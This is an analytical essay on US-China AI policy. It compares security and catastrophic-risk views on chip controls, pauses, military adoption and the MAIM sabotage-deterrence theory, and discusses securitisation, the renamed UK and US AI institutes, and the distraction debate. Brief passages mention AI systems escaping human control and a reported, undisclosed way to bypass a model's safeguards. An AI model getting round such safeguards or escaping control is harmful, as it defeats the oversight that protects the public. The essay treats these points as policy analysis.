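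Others on the catastrophic-risk side reacted to the letter in very different ways. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Peter Wildeford, the IAPS co-founder, didn't think anyone wanted to stop AI now, but said the letter read almost like "a call for help". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who helped write the plan for a negotiated pause that Kimmel criticised, became more optimistic because so many people had signed.

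Washington's reaction was more cautious. The Institute for Progress wants preparation to start now, but its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in Noahpinion, leaves open whether pacing would do more good than harm. It would restrict only work that could lead to serious and irreversible damage, and it also recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a national-security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers why the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

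China's response was not encouraging either. By mid-September it was calling the companies' appeals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

The two groups probably disagree more about a slowdown than about anything else concerning China, but they could agree to prepare for one. Even a security official who never wants to slow down has reason to find out whether America could detect a rival breaking an agreement. The letter leaves out the hard question of whether America should ever slow down first.

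### Military use

CSET helps the American armed forces use AI. It says its researchers directly inform the Pentagon's policies on adopting AI, and it planned further studies of what prevents the armed forces from using AI well. One of its priorities for 2026 is how the United States can "responsibly adopt" AI for national security. The word "responsibly" can cover Danzig's worries about accidents, but the project is based on the premise that adoption should go ahead.

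GovAI's planned work on the subject is too new to show what its researchers will advise. Researchers in the tradition it came from treat military adoption as a danger in itself. An army that relies on fast automated systems may have less time to notice a false alarm, and its rival may feel obliged to automate too. Brookings says Washington and Beijing both recognise the risk of unintended escalation, and this was one reason its dialogue with Tsinghua survived.

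Refusing to adopt AI can also be dangerous. Forethought is a research group concerned with catastrophic risk, and its paper *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that officials who fall behind may later adopt powerful systems in a hurry. It suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government, and identifying the worst mistakes in advance. The paper is about government in general, but its argument applies well to armed forces, which are likely to face the greatest pressure to hurry in a crisis.

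CSET and Forethought could therefore agree on early, well-tested adoption for many purposes, but they would probably disagree over systems whose main advantage is speed. The clearest common ground is nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use them, and Kimmel's former officials rated nuclear risk as one of the few topics worth discussing again.

### Superintelligence Strategy

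*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known attempt to combine the two frames. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. Schmidt founded SCSP, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which works for the Pentagon. They use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their theory of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), goes roughly like this:

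1. A state that builds superintelligence first might be able to dominate every other state. It might also lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would therefore have reason to fear both its success and its failure.
3. They could try to stop the project by spying on it, sabotaging its computers or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres.
4. Large data centres are hard to hide and fairly easy to damage, so the threat is credible.
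5. A government that expects sabotage will see little point in racing for a monopoly, and should hold back.

The first two steps combine the national security and catastrophic risk frames. A Chinese general can want to stop an American project without believing that AI could escape human control, and a researcher who fears loss of control doesn't have to care which country wins. The paper also recommends keeping dangerous AI and its chips away from terrorists, and strengthening America's economy and military, partly by making more chips in the United States.

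The theory looks weakest in its comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that has already happened, but under MAIM a government has to attack before superintelligence exists, based on uncertain intelligence about a data centre. To use invented numbers, suppose one in twenty large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and spies correctly identify 90% of these but also flag 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

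The Cairo Review essay, which is about the race for superintelligence in general, describes the same danger. It argues that nobody will know exactly when a company is close to superintelligence, and that this uncertainty could lead either government to consider a pre-emptive strike. China might also act against Taiwan, where most of the leading AI chips are made. Even a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead may be enough to start a conflict.

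Sabotage may also fail to delay a project for long. A government could disperse its computers or defend them better, and new algorithms might reduce the computing it needs. Stronger defenses would weaken the deterrent, but without them the computers would be easier for criminals to attack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that governments will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree in advance on what would provoke it. That seems right, and it gives governments a reason to talk. But agreeing in advance means MAIM needs much of the communication and monitoring that its supporters may have hoped to avoid.

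Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, summarises a list of seven American strategies in his newsletter. One of them, also called deterrence, is stricter because the United States would halt its own frontier development above defined thresholds too. This would make American demands on China easier to defend, but it would be much harder to win support for in Washington.

### Is China trying to build general AI?

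Most of this advice depends partly on what China wants. Hannas and his CSET colleague Huey-Meei Chang say that China is aggressively pursuing AGI by several routes, while American companies concentrate on generative AI. They rely mostly on what Chinese scientists and officials write. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), which they wrote with two colleagues, describes leading scientists' doubts that language models alone can produce general intelligence, and the alternatives those scientists favour. Another report from that year covers Wuhan's plans for "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

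This is good evidence that some Chinese researchers take AGI seriously. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, also found a paper in which Peking University scientists call catastrophe the default result of an "intelligence explosion". Wasil and Durgin were looking for statements about extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are.

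The evidence is weaker on how much the Chinese state cares. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said they want to put AI to practical use and are building up everything from chips to applications (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl likewise calls the idea of a single finish line misleading and says the two countries are following different paths.

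Chan and the CSET researchers may be describing different people. A government can fund several kinds of AGI research without making AGI its main aim. Figures on how much money and computing power China gives each route would help settle this. Published papers and local plans are poor substitutes, because Chinese scientists, like American ones, have reasons to describe their work in whatever terms attract funding.

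If Hannas and Chang are right, their finding would weaken Khan's case, because chip controls would do less to slow a route that needs little computing power. It would also be a problem for anyone who wants a verified slowdown, because an agreement that limited large training runs could miss the same research. If Chan is right, America has less reason to fear that China would use a pause to reach AGI first, though America might still fall behind in putting AI to use.

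| Question | Typical security advice | Typical catastrophic-risk advice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should America sell advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China? | Restrict sales, to limit military use and keep a lead | Restrict sales, to limit the number of frontier developers and gain time for safety | High on the measure, low on how to use the lead |
| Should it make agreements with China? | Start with narrow talks, and protect American technology | Start with shared dangers, and prepare to verify larger agreements | High on talks, low on the prospects for a treaty |
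| Should it slow frontier development? | Rarely, and not while China continues | Prepare to slow down; some want to stop much sooner | Moderate on preparing, low on acting first |
| Should armed forces adopt AI? | Yes, with testing and human responsibility | Cautiously, with limits where speed could cause escalation | High on nuclear weapons, moderate elsewhere |

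## What is gained and lost when catastrophic risk is presented as national security?

People who warn about catastrophic risks from AI often get further with officials if they describe those risks as threats to national security. The group that pushed chip controls through the White House similarly raised nuclear weapons and codebreaking before it raised very powerful AI. But presenting a risk this way affects which agency deals with it, how much that agency keeps secret and which parts of the problem it neglects.

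### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists call this process securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to American debates about AI. In outline, it works like this:

1. A speaker with some authority names a threat to the survival of something valuable.
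2. The speaker says the threat is urgent and that ordinary politics can't deal with it.
3. An audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts or rejects this claim.
4. If the audience accepts it, the government can take exceptional measures, such as acting in secret or bypassing its usual procedures.

An attempt to securitise an issue succeeds if it persuades people, whether or not the danger is real, so a government can securitise something harmless and neglect something deadly. Saying that somebody is securitising AI is therefore not in itself a criticism, since emergency measures are an abuse if the danger is imaginary but may be overdue if it is real.

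The speaker also has to say what is in danger. Usually it is a state, but it can be humanity, a case Buzan and Wæver later discussed as "macrosecuritisation". A speaker who says the state is in danger has to persuade one government, which already has an army, a budget and the power to make laws. Nobody has the authority to act for humanity, so warning of a danger to humanity means persuading several great powers, including some that distrust each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a 2023 thesis by Nathan Sears, who blames great-power rivalry for the failure of earlier attempts. States may also hold people's loyalty better because, unlike humanity, they have rivals to define themselves against.

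In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, also warned about extremely powerful AI in his essay *Situational Awareness*, but he was worried about the rivalry between the "free world" and China. A reader convinced by the statement might want a treaty with China, but one convinced by the essay would probably want to win the rivalry.

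Speakers can also describe the same danger as a threat from an enemy, which calls for defence, or as a risk, a set of conditions that could lead to harm, which calls for precautions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both kinds of language in 25 documents and statements. In a report by Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 10.67% of the passages they coded concerned militarisation and 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. They also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report.

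Twenty-five hand-picked texts can't show how common each kind of language is. But both of these documents treated AI as a security matter and led in quite different directions, so not every security argument is an argument for an arms race.

### The case for the security framing

Security officials already have money, legal powers and experience of planning for events that have never happened. Biden's order could rely on the Defense Production Act instead of waiting for a new law. A government that treats AI as a security matter can also use its existing laboratories, secure buildings and cleared staff. Creating all of this for a new risk would take years.

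The framing is also accurate for some catastrophic risks. An attack with a pathogen designed with AI, or an AI-assisted attack on the electrical grid, would be a national security emergency by any definition. Measures against such attacks often protect foreigners too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that limits what AI models can do in biology, or tightens checks on orders of synthetic DNA, to protect its own citizens. Similarly, a company that secures its model against Chinese spies makes the model harder for terrorists to steal.

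They find a precedent in biological weapons. The United States ended its programme partly to stop such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention after they had begun to disarm out of self-interest. The precedent is encouraging, but biological weapons were unreliable and hard to aim, so generals could give them up fairly easily. They will find it much harder to give up AI because it is useful for almost everything an army does.

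Supporters also hope that security policies will survive a change of government, but the record is mixed. The chip controls lasted beyond Biden's presidency, but his reporting rules did not. Britain's AI institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name. Whether a policy lasts may depend more on its association with a particular president than on whether he called it security.

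### The case against

The most serious objection is that the framing can justify a race. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, criticises Anthropic for arguing both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that America should keep a decisive lead over China. If AI could enable catastrophic attacks, America has a stronger case for keeping chips from China, but China also has more reason to see American AI companies as part of a military project and any safety standard they propose as an attempt to hold it back. China already seems to be reacting this way, having dismissed the companies' 2026 appeal for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic. An official who hears only that America should keep its lead could also easily forget Danzig's 2018 warning that technological superiority would not prevent accidents.

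Security agencies also keep secrets. According to the same essay, a June 2026 executive order lets AI companies volunteer their new models for 30 days of government access before release, with classified tests. That year the government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed there was a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It gave no public evidence, and Anthropic said the problem was limited. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a way to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the government or the company was right, and other developers can't learn from an undisclosed failure.

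Presenting catastrophic risk as national security may also lead officials to study only the risks that come from enemies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, the centralisation of power by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%. Even the leading risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been at random (12.5%). A security agency is well suited to work on weapons and cyberattacks but badly placed to prevent the centralisation of power, because it may be one of the institutions gaining power.

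Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains why these problems are easy to miss. He calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that groups can work on it together without agreeing what it means. American chip controls, for example, appeal both to people who want to stay ahead of China and to people worried about extinction. Wang objects that this agreement hides a trade-off, because worse relations with China could increase the risk of catastrophe.

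### Military safety standards

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race and of extinction has weakened the safety standards for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should calculate a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. No government has agreed such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own standards instead, which favour rapid adoption.

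Their best example is the "safety case". In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The claim can be very exact. At the strictest standard level they describe, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies now use the term for arguments that a model will not, for instance, "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they don't give a number or define catastrophe.

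The two authors think military buyers may mistake this for the older, stricter kind of assurance. A model can score well on general tests and still be unfit to help choose targets. They report that the Israeli army has used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. In the United States, a Pentagon task force on evaluating these models chose broad capability tests over traditional defence testing. It ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

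Their complaint about standards is convincing, but their account of who is to blame is less so. They claim that AI's promoters want faster adoption to keep ahead of China, citing, among other sources, articles co-written by Anthropic's chief executive and by Hendrycks and Schmidt. But other people who fear catastrophe want armies to adopt AI more slowly. Generals worried about China and companies that want contracts are enough to explain the haste, and the Pentagon would presumably still want these tools even if nobody had warned of extinction.

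Defenders of capability tests can also reply that the tests serve a different purpose from a traditional safety case. A safety case covers one use in one setting, but a general-purpose model may have millions of users, some of whom will look for uses that its developer forbids, so somebody has to find out what the most malicious users could do with it. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic tests of this kind can be useful, though they call many of the feared capabilities speculative. That claim became harder to defend a year after they made it in April 2025, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking abilities.

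Khlaaf and Myers West mainly object to using such tests to approve a military system. The reply doesn't justify that use, because a model that finds software flaws better than any human may still mistake a family car for a military vehicle.

### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Both governments then removed "safety" from their institute's name, which gives some evidence of what a new label changes.

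On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would assess frontier AI with the defence ministry's scientists. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

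A new team is a change, but Kyle was mostly right. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, written ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He also wrote that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. Loss of control therefore stayed on the agenda, although Kyle had said in Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", according to the government's *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

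TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented the new name as a turn away from AI's wider effects on society. The institute's later work doesn't fit that description very well. One of its studies, published in December 2025, found that training language models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive on political issues, and less accurate. Another found that nearly a tenth of British people used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. Both studies are of interest even if no terrorist or hostile state is involved. The institute's stated mission is still to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", and doesn't mention security. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and moved the institute to the centre of government.

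The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. He still told it to test AI for national security risks, but only "demonstrable" ones. His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and he did not mention loss of control. CAISI also had to assess rival countries' AI and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. That September it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on cost and performance as well as security. The evaluation also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives.

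| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus | Safety as the stated mission |
| Kept | Tests of frontier models; work on loss of control and effects on society | Voluntary agreements with AI companies; tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks |
| Added | Criminal misuse team; closer work with police and defence officials | Assessments of rival countries' AI; opposition to burdensome foreign rules |

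CAISI has kept its access to companies. The Cairo Review reports that xAI, Google and Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to voluntary evaluations, although the Commerce Department soon took down its page announcing this.

The British case suggests that an institute can adopt a security label and keep most of its research on catastrophic risk. The American case is harder to interpret because "standards and innovation" isn't a security label, and the new government wanted less regulation whatever the institute was called. Lists of topics also don't show how much staff time each one gets. An institute can keep loss of control in its plans but assign only two researchers to it, so budgets by team would be better evidence.

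### Does catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Before either government renamed its institute, critics were already saying that the focus on catastrophic risk itself drew attention away from other problems. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji worried that lawmakers would neglect biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress has very little time for technology and asked, "If you only have one shot, what do you do?" A RAND spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk at once.

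Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this charge on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated what AI could do, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

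Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But the headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

In the second experiment, however, headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, a change small enough to be chance. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, though years of alarming coverage might have a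 different effect.

The study is much weaker evidence about lawmakers. Its main conclusion rests on ratings that let people report being very worried about two things at once, without having to choose between them. A Senate committee that uses its one AI hearing of the month for bioweapons can't also use it for hiring software, and a senator with one adviser on AI will hear mostly about whatever that adviser knows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

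Congress's record gives the charge only weak support. Arnold and Toner wrote in August 2024 that dozens of AI bills had mostly stalled, and that quarrels between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms were helping the companies' lobbyists. If catastrophic risk had used up Congress's one chance to legislate, we would expect a federal law on it, but there is none. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. Not all lawmakers were distracted, either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

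It is also hard to say what caused the attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then distract from current harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT produced both the investment and the fear. A proper test of the distraction claim would require tracking hearings, advisers and enforcement budgets for each kind of harm over several years.

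The British institute is the clearest case of a present harm being dropped, but it doesn't quite fit the critics' account. The institute dropped bias when the government adopted the language of security, in the same week that its minister was rejecting doomsayers. Two other present harms, fraud and child sexual abuse, gained a new team. The difference seems to be that criminals cause these harms. A biased hiring system can hurt people without anyone intending it, and so can an AI system that its developers no longer control.
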